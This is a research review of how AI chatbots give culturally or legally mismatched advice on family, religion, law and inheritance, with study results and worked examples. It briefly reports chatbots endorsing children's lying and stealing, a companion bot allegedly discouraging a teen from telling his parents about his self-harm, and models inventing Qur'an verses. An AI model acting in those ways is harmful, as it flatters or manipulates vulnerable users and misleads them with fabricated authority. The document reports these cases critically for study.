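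There are few direct reports of AI advice clashing with a user's culture, and most come from Saudi Arabia. Alzahrani and Sharma (2026), in *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, interviewed 13 Saudi parents, ten teachers and eight children aged 7 to 17, and analysed about 2,000 posts on Reddit and X. One X user had consulted ChatGPT about a problem with their mother and was shocked when it replied that she didn't deserve respect. Alzahrani and Sharma see this as a conflict with Saudi values of family unity and respect for elders. We don't know how old the user was, what the mother had done or exactly what ChatGPT wrote. As reported, the reply would probably offend many Americans too.

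Parents also said their children had asked chatbots whether it was fine to lie to parents, steal money or delay prayers, and the chatbots usually agreed. If that is accurate, the problem is mostly sycophancy, because no culture teaches children to steal from their parents and only the question about prayers depends on a particular religion.

In another case, ChatGPT seems to have been more conservative than the family wanted. A mother reported that her child had asked it whether men are in charge of women, and that it said yes. The researchers were troubled by the effect of this on how boys treat their sisters. The child's words are close to a common translation of a Qur'anic verse whose meaning Muslims dispute, so ChatGPT may have been repeating scripture. It may instead have given the answer it associated with a Saudi user, which would be a stereotype mismatch.

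Sometimes talking to a chatbot breaks a norm, whatever it advises. One teacher described a pupil who told a chatbot about her parents' separation and thanked it for its trust. In many Saudi families, private matters belong to the whole household, and parents consider it wrong for a daughter to discuss them with an outsider.

Evidence from elsewhere is less dramatic. *Who Guides Whom?* (2026) reports interviews with 38 adults from Muslim families in Bangladesh. One mother asked ChatGPT for help after a teacher complained that her son was inattentive and muttered to himself in class. It suggested spending more time with him, talking to him and telling him stories. She did so and thought he improved. Nothing in this advice seems to conflict with Bangladeshi family norms. The families' concerns about AI were mainly emotional dependence and fake religious material.

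LSE's *Children and young people across the world call for safer, fairer AI* (2025) reports on interviews with children in Brazil, India, Kenya and Thailand, who were often aware of cultural bias. The researchers concluded that AI frequently fails to respect the children's circumstances and needs, but the announcement gives no example of advice that contradicted a parent. In *MinorBench* (2025), two primary school teachers described pupils asking a science chatbot things they might never ask an adult, such as how to kiss a girl in secret. The chatbot's explicit answers sometimes shocked the class, but they were unsuitable for the pupils' age, whatever their culture.

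There are a few credible reports of clashes, nearly all second-hand and without transcripts. They cannot show how often pastoral advice conflicts with a family's beliefs.

### Teaching contested subjects

A lesson can conflict with a school's values even when it sounds neutral. A chatbot that sets out the arguments for and against sex before marriage treats its morality as an open question. A religious school may want its pupils to know those arguments without suggesting that the question is open. A secular school would object to a chatbot that taught one religion's answer as settled. Evolution is different, because a correct account of the science is still correct if a school dislikes it.

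No published test seems to compare AI-generated lessons on such subjects with what schools or parents wanted. Pourdavood found that Claude was mostly directive about gender and family, which suggests that clashes are likely. But that finding came from requests for personal advice, and a chatbot might be more reserved when a teacher asks it for a worksheet.

The existing evidence mostly shows unease. A Saudi teacher worried that pupils would ask chatbots whether God exists before they had a firm religious grounding. One Saudi parent let her children look up religious questions on Google but not ChatGPT, because they go back to an adult when they find conflicting links but not when they get a single confident answer. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* cites research finding that students in religious education liked using chatbots but their teachers hesitated to hand over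 authority.

Some opponents object to AI in schools generally. In *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?* (2025), a Taiwanese teacher described conservative religious and political groups campaigning against "advanced teaching concepts". The teacher doubted that these groups spoke for actual parents or students.

Teachers can limit what a classroom chatbot discusses. The teachers in *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) wanted to set topic boundaries and control which sources the chatbot used. This gives teachers some of the control that the AI company would otherwise have. Country-specific rules for children's chatbots would similarly give some of that control to governments, and either the teacher or the government may disagree with the parents.

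### Parents, and pupils who disagree with them

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every country has joined, protects parents' right to guide their children, including in matters of religion, in a way that suits the child's growing maturity. It also says that education should develop respect for the child's parents and cultural identity. A chatbot that routinely taught young children to disregard their parents would be hard to reconcile with the convention.

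The same treaty gives children rights of their own, including freedom of expression and conscience, access to information, and privacy. Atabey et al. (2025), in *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, used the treaty to assess AI products and warned that the companion service Character.AI might violate several of these rights. They were mainly concerned about misleading content and emotional dependence, but the right to information also matters when a pupil has a question their parents would rather they didn't ask.

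Parents and children may disagree about what their family's values are. In *Who Guides Whom?*, a Bangladeshi mother recalled that her daughters were free to go anywhere as long as they said where. Her youngest daughter remembered having to give up sport at school because the sun would burn her skin and spoil her chances of marriage, while the boys kept playing. If a girl in that position asked a chatbot whether she should keep playing, an answer based only on her mother's account of the family would leave out the girl's own view, which is no more foreign to Bangladesh than her mother's.

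Chatbots also must not defer to parents about violence. One man in the same study thought that some beating is necessary, while another wanted the law to punish teachers who beat pupils. If a child tells a chatbot that they are being beaten, it should help them find safety, whichever view the family takes.

Alzahrani and Sharma sympathise with the parents they interviewed, but warn that a blanket ban on asking AI about religion could stop children from asking sincere questions or push them to look for answers elsewhere, unsupervised. Letting parents read their children's chats creates a similar conflict. One mother read the conversations on the ChatGPT account she shared with her child and discovered that the child was being bullied. Another child was afraid of parents seeing the chat history and thought ChatGPT shouldn't save it. A seven-year-old in the study who had asked how to make up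 with her siblings would lose little if her mother read the question. But a seventeen-year-old who has begun to doubt her family's religion may not ask about it if she expects her parents to read the conversation, because she could lose a great deal.

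## What goes wrong when people ask AI about the law?

A Chinese student in the United States who asks a chatbot in Chinese about taxes may get instructions for filing in China. This is a framework mismatch. A legal answer can apply the wrong country's law, or it can apply the right country's law but leave out the religious or customary law that the person also follows.

### Guessing the country from the language

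*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested how models answer when a question names no country. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", and gave them in English and in Chinese to seven models, four from American companies and three from Chinese ones. They tested each topic under three conditions: no added instruction; an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise; and an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers relied on. A second person independently coded 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83%.

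The study's headline figures, 74.5% and 53.3%, come from the third condition only. The other two rows below combine results that the paper gives separately for American and Chinese models.

| Instruction to the model | English questions answered with US rules | Chinese questions answered with Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25.2% | 45.2% |
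| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Without an instruction to give one answer, most English replies compared several countries or kept to general principles, and about a quarter assumed the United States. Adding the instruction tripled that share. It made little difference in Chinese, where about half the replies assumed China in every condition. Few real apps are likely to include such an instruction, so the first two rows are a better guide to everyday use.

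The language of the question mattered more than where the developer was based. When they had to give one answer, the Chinese models used US rules for 81.1% of English questions, compared with 69.6% for the American models. But the wording of the Chinese questions may also have pointed to mainland China, because they used simplified characters, which are standard there but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one used the mainland term for an administrative appeal.

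Migrants are the most likely to write in one country's language and live under another country's law. A nurse from Chengdu who loses her job in Hamburg might ask an AI in Chinese how long she has to claim unemployment benefit. If it answered with Chinese rules and named a Chinese government office, she would notice the mistake. If it gave only a deadline and a list of documents, she might not notice, because she has never claimed benefits in Germany. Someone who grew up in Germany would be more likely to spot the error, but would probably have asked in German.

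English speakers outside the United States face a similar risk. Wang and Suresh mention a Canadian trade magazine's report of accountants correcting AI tax advice that applied US rules to Canadians. Wang and Suresh did not study users, so we don't know how often people act on such advice. Their 60 questions also gave only a topic, whereas people often mention a city, a currency or an employer that reveals the country. None of the questions concerned marriage, divorce or inheritance.

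A second study covers more languages but includes many questions that are not about law. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions in 12 languages, such as when the tax year ends or what the emergency phone number is. In languages other than English, 50% of replies included the US answer. Coincidence would explain about 26%, since some countries share an answer with the United States.

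That sounds worse than it is, because the most common pattern, in 17.5% of replies, was a correct local answer with the American one added unnecessarily. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a model gave the date of the US Constitution in reply to a French question about when "the constitution" was signed. Wang and Suresh found hardly any Chinese questions answered with US rules because they recorded the main framework of each reply, while Mor-Lan and colleagues counted any reply that included the US answer.

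The models also treated countries that share a language unequally. In Spanish, they favoured answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina over those for Honduras, Bolivia and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti and Mali. They generally favoured countries with larger populations, though population explained only about 40% of the variation. A Honduran worker who asks about severance pay in Spanish may therefore get an answer based on Mexican law, even from a model that does not default to US law.

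### When the user names the place

If the user names the place, the model doesn't have to infer it, but it still has to describe the local law correctly. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit, covering housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. They removed clues to the original location and put each problem to three models as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to cite and summarise a law. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, then looked up the law and checked the summary.

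| City | Answers with any error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Some of the minor errors would hardly matter to a user. In one, a model correctly said that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection. Major errors were nearly twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles. The models cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, 32 times and never summarised it correctly. They did better with Australia's national employment law, where 39% of summaries contained an error. Curran and colleagues suggest that models were trained on less text about the laws of smaller jurisdictions. This fits the results, but three cities are too few to establish it.

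Newer models seem much better than those from late 2024. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it. When the question named the country, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right answer 98% to 100% of the time.

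Those scores partly reflect how the researchers built the test. They kept a question only if three other leading models all agreed on its answer, which removed many questions that models find hard. The models were also much less reliable at citing the right legal sources than at choosing the right answer. A person with a real dispute has no list of options to choose from, and may need the exact source to convince a landlord or a court.

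Another part of the test asked the models to match three conclusions to the right countries. Claude matched all three correctly 86.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 43.7% and Gemini 40.5%. GPT-5.6 and Gemini did surprisingly badly given their almost perfect scores on each country separately, and a much smaller Chinese model beat them both. The format of the task may be partly responsible. Still, people whose lives involve two countries often need this kind of comparison, and asking about one country at a time looks safer.

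### When two laws apply to the same person

Many countries have legal pluralism, meaning that more than one body of law applies in the same place, often depending on a person's religion or community. In these countries, the user's location alone doesn't determine which law applies.

India is the largest example. Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs marry, divorce and inherit under one group of statutes, Muslims under Muslim personal law, and Christians and Parsis under statutes of their own. Many tribal communities follow their own customs. Couples of any religion can instead choose a civil marriage under the Special Marriage Act of 1954. The law can also depend on the state. Since January 2025, Uttarakhand has applied a single civil code to nearly all its residents, but not to tribal communities. If a Muslim in Uttarakhand asks about inheritance, an AI could therefore give rules that apply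 to Muslims in Delhi but no longer apply in Uttarakhand.

The Muslim law that Indian courts apply also differs from the law in classical legal manuals. Traditional Hanafi scholars disapproved of a husband divorcing his wife by saying "talaq" three times at once, but they considered the divorce effective. India's Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 2017, and Parliament made it a crime in 2019. A chatbot that relied on the manuals could tell a woman that her marriage was over when she was still married under Indian law.

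Israel gives religious courts even more control. Two Jewish citizens can divorce only through a rabbinical court, even if they had a civil wedding abroad, although civil family courts can deal with property and children. Muslims, Druze and members of recognised churches have their own courts. Advice to file for divorce in a civil court is correct in most Western countries but would send a Jewish couple in Israel to the wrong court.

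In England, civil and religious divorce are separate, and a person may need both. A civil court ends the legal marriage, but a couple who also had a Jewish wedding remain married under Jewish law until the husband gives his wife a *get*, a bill of divorce, and she accepts it. An observant woman without a *get* cannot remarry within her religion. Conversely, a divorce from a rabbinical court or sharia council in England does not end a civil marriage.

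The sequence of steps can also matter. An English judge can delay a Jewish couple's final civil order until they have taken the steps needed for a religious divorce. This may be a wife's best leverage if her husband refuses to give her a *get*, but she has to ask before the order becomes final. A chatbot could give her accurate instructions for finishing the civil divorce as quickly as possible and still cause her to miss that chance.

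A secular woman may not need any of this, so the chatbot should first ask whether the couple had a religious wedding and whether a religious divorce matters to her.

### How well models know Islamic law

A model that asks about religion still has to get the religious rules right. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this for Islamic law. An expert in Islamic law took questions and answers from 38 legal texts, and the team turned them into 718 test items covering seven schools, including two Shia ones. The items focus on matters such as contracts, property and the family, unlike the questions about worship discussed earlier. Of the nine models tested, GPT-5 did best, with 67.65%.

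That score is the average of 13 kinds of task, each with equal weight, so five questions comparing different schools or jurists count as much as 267 questions about whether a named book covers a topic. Across all items, GPT-5 got 77% right. Neither figure is a good guide to how it would advise a client, because 71% of the items test recall, much of it about who wrote a book or what it contains. Listing the conditions that a legal text sets for a contract is closer to what a client needs, and GPT-5 scored only 47% on that task.

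The test also included 51 questions with a false assumption built in. According to the paper's abstract, six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of these, but its results table shows five models above that level with worked examples in the prompt and four without. Rates with the examples ranged from 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 86% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. However, 45 of the 51 false assumptions were about a book's author, school or period. Accepting them shows gaps in a model's knowledge of the literature, and is weaker evidence that the model would confirm a user's mistaken belief about, for example, the terms of a divorce.

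Results on newer models are mixed. *Ansari* (2026) describes an Islamic assistant of the same name, which looks up religious texts before it answers. Elmahjub's team gave the same test to the assistant running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It challenged 96.1% of the false assumptions, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5, but its overall score of 64.5% was slightly lower than GPT-5's.

On *IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026), another test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.89 out of 1 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.83 across seven fields of Islamic scholarship. Its law questions all draw on works from the Shafi'i tradition, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can distinguish between the schools. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) covers the four main Sunni schools but no Shia ones. On it, the Ansari assistant tended to give Shafi'i answers, which could mislead users in Pakistan or Turkey, where most Muslims are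 Hanafi.

Islamic inheritance law is one area where the strongest models do well. Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, gave seven models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored above 90%, while four others scored below 50%. Some open models justified their answers with invented verses of the Qur'an. *MAWARITH* (2026), which has models work through cases step by step, found a similar gap: one commercial model scored about 90% and all the open ones scored below 50%.

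These tests specify that Islamic inheritance rules apply, but a real user may not. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rules vary between legal schools and between national civil codes, so a model can do the arithmetic correctly and still divide the estate under the wrong law.

### Dividing one estate under different laws

Suppose a man dies without a will, leaving a wife, a son and a daughter. His parents are dead, and £240,000 remains after his debts and funeral are paid for.

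Under standard Sunni rules, a wife receives one eighth (3/24) when her husband leaves children, which here is £30,000. The children share the remaining 21/24, with the son receiving twice as much as the daughter, so he gets 14/24 (£140,000) and she gets 7/24 (£70,000).

England and Wales have a different rule for people who die without a will. The surviving spouse takes the personal belongings, the first £322,000 (the figure set in 2023) and half of anything above that. The children share the other half equally. This estate is below the threshold, so the wife receives everything. If the estate were £1 million, she would receive £661,000 and each child £169,500.

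The wife's share depends on whether English law recognises her marriage. Some Muslim couples in England have a religious wedding but never register a civil marriage. If she and her husband did this, she has no automatic share of the estate, and the children divide it equally. She could ask a court for financial provision, but that might mean bringing a claim against her own children.

The last row of the table shows that the law a couple marries under can also change the result in India. If a Muslim couple married under the Special Marriage Act, a civil statute governs inheritance instead of Muslim personal law.

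| Law that applies | Wife | Son | Daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Sunni shares | 3/24 | 14/24 | 7/24 |
| England and Wales, legally married | 24/24 | 0 | 0 |
| England and Wales, religious wedding only | 0 | 12/24 | 12/24 |
| India, Muslim couple married under the Special Marriage Act | 8/24 | 8/24 | 8/24 |

Before giving any of these figures, a chatbot should ask where the man had his permanent home and where his property is. A house in Lahore would normally pass under Pakistani law even if English law covered his savings. The chatbot should also ask how and where the couple married, whether there is a will, and which other relatives are alive. Under the Sunni rules, for example, if the man's mother were alive, she would take 4/24, leaving the children 17/24 to share instead of 21/24.

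The right advice also depends on whether the family wants to follow religious rules and, if so, which school's. Many Shia jurists, for instance, hold that a widow cannot inherit land from her husband.

The right advice also depends on who is asking. If the man is still alive, he can write a will that follows the Sunni shares, although in England his wife could later ask a court for more. If he has died and his widow is asking, she may keep the whole £240,000 under English law, but she can give the children their £210,000 if she believes the Sunni shares are binding.

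If a chatbot told her only the Sunni shares, she could give up most of her money believing she had no choice, and her son would have a reason not to correct her. A devout woman told only the English rule could be left holding money she would consider her children's.

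## Does culturally incongruent advice harm the people who receive it?

Nobody has shown whether culturally incongruent advice leaves people worse off on average. Researchers have studied some of the steps by which a mismatched answer could lead to harm, but no study has followed users through all of them.

### From answer to harm

Usually, four things have to happen before advice does harm. The user receives a mismatched answer, trusts it, acts on it, and ends up worse off than with the advice they would otherwise have had. If each term is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened, then

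P(harm) = P(received) × P(trusted) × P(acted on) × P(worse off)

Harm is rare if any of these is close to zero, however worrying the others look.

There is good evidence that people receive culturally mismatched answers, but not of how often this happens. There is also some evidence that people trust these answers, since Muslim users were often satisfied with religious answers that scholars wanted corrected.

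Sharing a user's values is not the only way to win trust. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 English speakers in the United States and Britain, then showed them three chatbots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, the researchers assumed that a person would favour the option that fitted the stronger of two competing values. When participants chose which chatbot they would ask, the results were:

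| Chatbot's recommendation | Chatbot's reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| The option the person's values favour | The person's stronger value | 31% |
| The option the person's values favour | The competing value | 29% |
| The opposite option | The person's stronger value | 40% |

Nearly a third of choices went to a chatbot that argued from the value the person cared about less. People with firm values may be more cautious. When participants could turn down all three chatbots, those in the top third for strength of preference between values did so 17% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the bottom third. But the study did not require anyone to follow the advice, and it did not compare cultures.

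A trial in Britain provides good evidence that people act on AI advice, but there is almost no evidence that culturally incongruent advice leaves them worse off than other advice would. Without the AI, Kohli's client in Toronto might have asked a wise aunt, or a friend who would have told him to stop answering the phone.

Culturally incongruent advice can harm users even if they don't follow it. A user may distrust the answer and give up on getting help, or may be upset by it.

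### The British trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The 2,302 participants were broadly representative of British adults. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The groups differed in whether the model was told to stress safety, whether it was told to suggest concrete actions, and whether it had personal information about the participant. A ninth group talked to the model about hobbies.

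Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the model had also made suggestions. People reported following high-stakes advice almost as often as trivial advice. More than 60% said they had taken the recommended step even when it was hard to reverse or had serious consequences.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups did slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 points. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better, so there was no clear lasting effect. In every group, about 6–8% of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

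The trial recorded participants' religion but did not measure whether the advice fitted their culture. Believers were more likely than others to follow the advice. This could put them at greater risk if the advice clashed with their faith, but they may have received advice that suited them. A filter replaced replies that looked harmful by standards from clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors. Advice to a son to set boundaries with his mother could meet those standards and still be wrong for his family.

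An average can also hide harm to a minority. If one participant in ten received mismatched advice and lost 0.3 points of well-being as a result, the average would fall by only 0.03, well within the trial's margin of error. Two to three weeks is also too short to see the outcome of many family quarrels. Because the comparison group talked about hobbies, the trial can't show whether the advice was better or worse than a relative's or a priest's.

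### Grading the possible harms

In the table below, "observed" means someone has documented the harm in a real user. "Inferred" means there is evidence of answers or reactions that could lead to the harm, but not of the harm itself. "Conjectured" means there is only a plausible explanation of how the harm could happen.

| Possible harm | After AI advice of any kind | Because of a cultural mismatch |
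|---|---|---|
| Abandoned help-seeking | Inferred | Inferred |
| Family rupture | Observed | Inferred |
| Invalid legal act | Observed, but the AI's role is disputed | Inferred |
| Invalid religious act | Inferred | Inferred |
| Self-doubt | Observed | Observed in one mild case |
| Narrowing of values across a population | Conjectured | Conjectured |

Nobody has documented a user who stopped looking for help altogether because a chatbot misunderstood their culture. The closest case is the Turkish participant who lost interest when ChatGPT suggested meditation, but that was an answer to a set question.

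The evidence on family rupture is stronger. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users had acted against their own values. About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed such signs. In one cluster of roughly 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me", and relationships often suffered.

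These cases show that AI-written messages can damage relationships, but the researchers did not examine culture. A text to an ex that sounded nothing like the sender would count, even if both people came from the same culture. The true rate is probably higher than 0.018%, because the count includes only people who mentioned their regret in the same conversation.

A test case from *JaleesBench* shows how a cultural mismatch could cause a similar rupture. The user wants to cut off their constantly critical mother and asks the AI to write the message. When the user adds that an online speaker has said Islam supports this, GPT-5.5 gives in. According to the paper, the advice would be reasonable in a secular setting, but following it would cut a tie that Islam treats as binding. The paper attributes the response to the model not knowing the user's faith, although the user's second message mentions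 Islam. The user and mother are invented, so the harm is inferred.

The claim that AI advice leads people to perform invalid religious acts is an inference from answers like the one that mixed two versions of a prayer the user planned to recite. Alzahrani and Sharma report that Saudi users on X have also accused ChatGPT and DeepSeek of inventing religious rulings. These users had spotted the errors, so they are less likely to have acted on them than someone who knew less.

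In the observed case of self-doubt, ChatGPT's answer about women leading prayer left a Muslim user "confused and shaken up". We don't know whether the distress lasted.

If millions of people take advice from a few models with similar preferences, their values could gradually converge. Models do have similar preferences in some tests, such as Rahman and Salam's, but no study has tracked whether users' values move towards those of the models. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own, but their data would not have shown a slow change that the user never noticed.

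*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions in which several people worried that AI would reinforce what users already believe about religion and morality. If this effect is stronger than the tendency of chatbots to make people's values more alike, those values would become more entrenched instead.

### Court cases and complaints

There seems to be no published court filing or formal complaint that blames harm on a cultural mismatch. Two cases come fairly close.

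In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), A.F., a Christian mother from Texas, told a US Senate subcommittee that chatbots on the companion app Character.AI had turned her autistic teenage son against his family and church. Her lawsuit, filed in December 2024, alleges that one character talked him out of showing his parents his self-inflicted injuries by suggesting that they wouldn't care. It also alleges that chatbots cited Bible passages to persuade him that Christians are sexist and hypocritical. He stopped going to church, no longer believes in God, and became so unwell that he needed psychiatric hospital care.

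If these allegations are true, the boy suffered severe harm, including giving up on seeking help and a break with his family. But according to the lawsuit, the cause was a product designed to keep users engaged and agree with their complaints. The product also allegedly told him that killing his parents was an understandable response to screen-time limits, which would be abusive in any culture. The alleged attacks on Christianity are closer to a value mismatch, but the case can't show how much they contributed to the harm.

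In the other case, a couple in the Dutch city of Zwolle asked a friend to conduct their civil ceremony in April 2025 and to keep it light-hearted. Dutch law requires the couple to declare that they accept each other as spouses and will fulfil the legal duties of marriage, but the ceremony left out this declaration. A court annulled the marriage in January 2026. According to DutchNews' *Dutch couple are “not married” due to ChatGPT speech fail* (2026), the couple asked to keep their original wedding date, which had a special meaning for them, but the judge refused.

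The ruling states that ChatGPT wrote the speech. The couple deny this in NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026), saying that their friend only asked ChatGPT whether his own text was legally valid. If so, ChatGPT presumably gave him false reassurance. Its answer may have been based on another country's weddings, but it is not public. The official supervising the ceremony did not object either, even after a guest asked whether the couple should repeat their vows.

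Both spouses were Dutch citizens, according to the law firm BUREN's Japanese translation of the ruling, *ChatGPTによって書かれた式辞に従って行われた婚姻が裁判所により取り消された事例* (2026). So the case shows a missed legal requirement, with no sign of a cultural clash. The couple have since remarried.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that this kind of harm is rare. A man who falls out with his mother after taking a chatbot's advice is unlikely to sue, and may blame himself or her. He also has no obvious legal claim, since the advice may have been factually correct.

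### Advice that helps because it breaks with local norms

Advice that conflicts with local norms can be what a person needs. In Jeripity Venkata's dilemma about a prescription the patient distrusts, the doctor has dismissed the patient's doubts and the family considers it improper to question doctors. A chatbot that suggested a second opinion would go against the family's norm but might prevent a medical mistake. In the dilemma about a relative who is harming outsiders, advice to keep quiet would spare the family shame, but the victims would suffer for it.

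People who ask a chatbot about such problems may also differ from most people in their country. A woman who asks whether to give up her job after marriage, as both families expect, may already disagree with her relatives or have nobody she can safely talk to, since a woman who is happy to give it up has little reason to ask. If 70% of people in a country favour deferring to parents, advice based on the majority view is wrong for the other 30%, and those people may make up more than 30% of the users who ask. No study has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason not to measure harm by distance from a national average.

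Park and colleagues' study adds some support, because participants most often chose the chatbot that used their own values to argue for the opposite option. They may have wanted an adviser who understood what they cared about but suggested another way to act on it. A daughter who wants to do right by her parents might welcome the argument that she can support them better by taking a job abroad. However, the study did not test whether such advice led to better decisions.

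There is no more proof that unconventional advice helps than that it harms. A chatbot that encourages a woman to defy her family may not know that her brother is violent or that she has nowhere else to live. The argument also applies mainly to mismatches in values, because a tenant who misses a deadline because a chatbot described another country's law gains no freedom from it.

### A study that could settle the question

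*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model for research on this question, although it did not test whether advice fitted users' cultures. In this Google DeepMind trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to their answers to a detailed survey, another's had access to earlier conversations, and a third's had no information about them. People's views of the chatbot changed over the five days, mostly because of repeated use, regardless of what information the chatbot had. A study that only compared users before and after would therefore have been misleading.

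A decisive trial could recruit adults in several countries, including immigrants, who faced a real decision involving family, faith or law. At the start, participants would record their priorities, the religious or legal rules they follow, and whom they would normally ask. The researchers would exclude anyone in danger at home and help them find support. They would then randomly assign everyone else to one of three groups:

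| Group | Source of advice |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | A standard model that knows basic facts such as the user's age, job and family situation |
| Informed chatbot | The same model with the same facts, plus the user's own statement of priorities and rules |
| Usual sources | Whomever the person would normally ask, without the study's chatbot |

Both chatbots need the same basic facts because personal information can change behaviour by itself. In the British trial, adding it raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Participants would score how well the advice fitted, as would raters from their own communities who did not know which chatbot had produced it. If the informed chatbot's advice fitted no better, the trial could not show whether culturally incongruent advice harms people.

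The main outcome would be whether participants, six months later, thought their decision was right by the priorities they recorded at the start. They would also judge it by their current priorities, in case the advice had changed what mattered to them. Researchers could separately record whether participants had sought professional help and were still in touch with their families. Lawyers or religious scholars could check any formal acts. Family harmony would be a poor main outcome, because a woman who left a violent husband against her parents' wishes would count as harmed.

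If the ordinary-chatbot group were less satisfied with their decisions than the informed-chatbot group, that would be good evidence that poor cultural fit does harm. If they were also less satisfied than people who asked their usual sources, the ordinary chatbot would be worse than the advice it replaced. The researchers should plan a separate analysis of people who felt under pressure from their families, because these people are the most likely to benefit from an outside view.

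Such a trial would have to be large. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, the usual approximation is

people per group ≈ 21 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 would require about 2,100 people in each group, or 6,300 in total, before allowing for dropouts. Even that sample would be too small to study very rare but serious harms. If one user in 10,000 entered an invalid marriage because of a chatbot, a group of 2,100 would probably contain no such case. Studying errors that rare would require a system for collecting incident reports, each with the full conversation and the law or religious school the user follows.

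## Can a model tell what a particular user values?

Users seldom tell a chatbot what they value, which makes it harder to fit advice to them. A woman who asks about back pain is unlikely to add that she makes no medical decision without her husband, since this may seem too ordinary to mention. The model has to infer her values from clues such as her country, her language and her earlier messages, any of which can be misleading.

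### Guessing from a profile

A user's country is a weak clue to their values. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies of cultural values. Differences between countries explained only 16% to 21% of the variation, according to the World Economic Forum's *Do you culturally stereotype your colleagues?* (2016), and the rest was between people in the same country. Suppose the figure is 20%, values follow a bell curve, and two countries' averages for family-mindedness are one standard deviation apart, a wider gap than between most pairs of countries. A random person from the more family-minded country would still be less family-minded than a random person from the other about one time in five. With half that gap, it would happen about one time in three.

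Naming a country made the advice in Jeripity Venkata's audit less individualist. That only helps users who resemble their country's average, and the advice to Japanese users may have followed an outdated idea of that average. Religion, income or occupation predicts people's answers to some World Values Survey questions much better than country does, according to *DVMap* (2026).

Even so, demographic details leave a lot unknown. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested how well four language models could predict individuals' answers to survey questions. On an American survey, a simple lookup based on demographics was right 58.9% of the time. The best model tied with it, and the weakest scored 49.6%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup was more accurate than all four models.

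A model can learn far more about a user's values from the user's own statements than from demographic details. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), a model predicted the World Values Survey answers of people in 12 countries from their demographic details and written descriptions of their values. Removing the demographic details lowered its accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. The descriptions helped the model a lot because they covered the same values the survey asks about. But once a user has explained what matters to them, their nationality seems to add very little.

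### Stereotyping as a cost of adaptation

A user profile can make a model more accurate on average and still push it towards stereotypes. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 people's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with the answers seven models gave on their behalf. The models were given either no information about the person, a profile (age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status), or an invented conversation between that person and a chatbot.

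The researchers counted how often the model's answers were closer than a person's own answers to the typical answers of that person's group. Another member of the group, chosen at random, would be closer about half the time. When given a profile of the person, GPT-5.1 was closer for 80.8% of people. The correlation between its answers and people's own answers rose only slightly, from 0.584 without any information to 0.613 with the profile.

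Cautious guessing explains part of this. Someone who knows only that a woman is 45, middle-class and has a degree does best by guessing typical answers, and always doing so would bring the guesses closer to the group for everyone. But one smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved towards the group for 69.4% of people even though the profile made it less accurate. In advice, such a guess does harm when the model treats it as something the user has said, as when it tells a woman with a Pakistani surname to get her parents' blessing.

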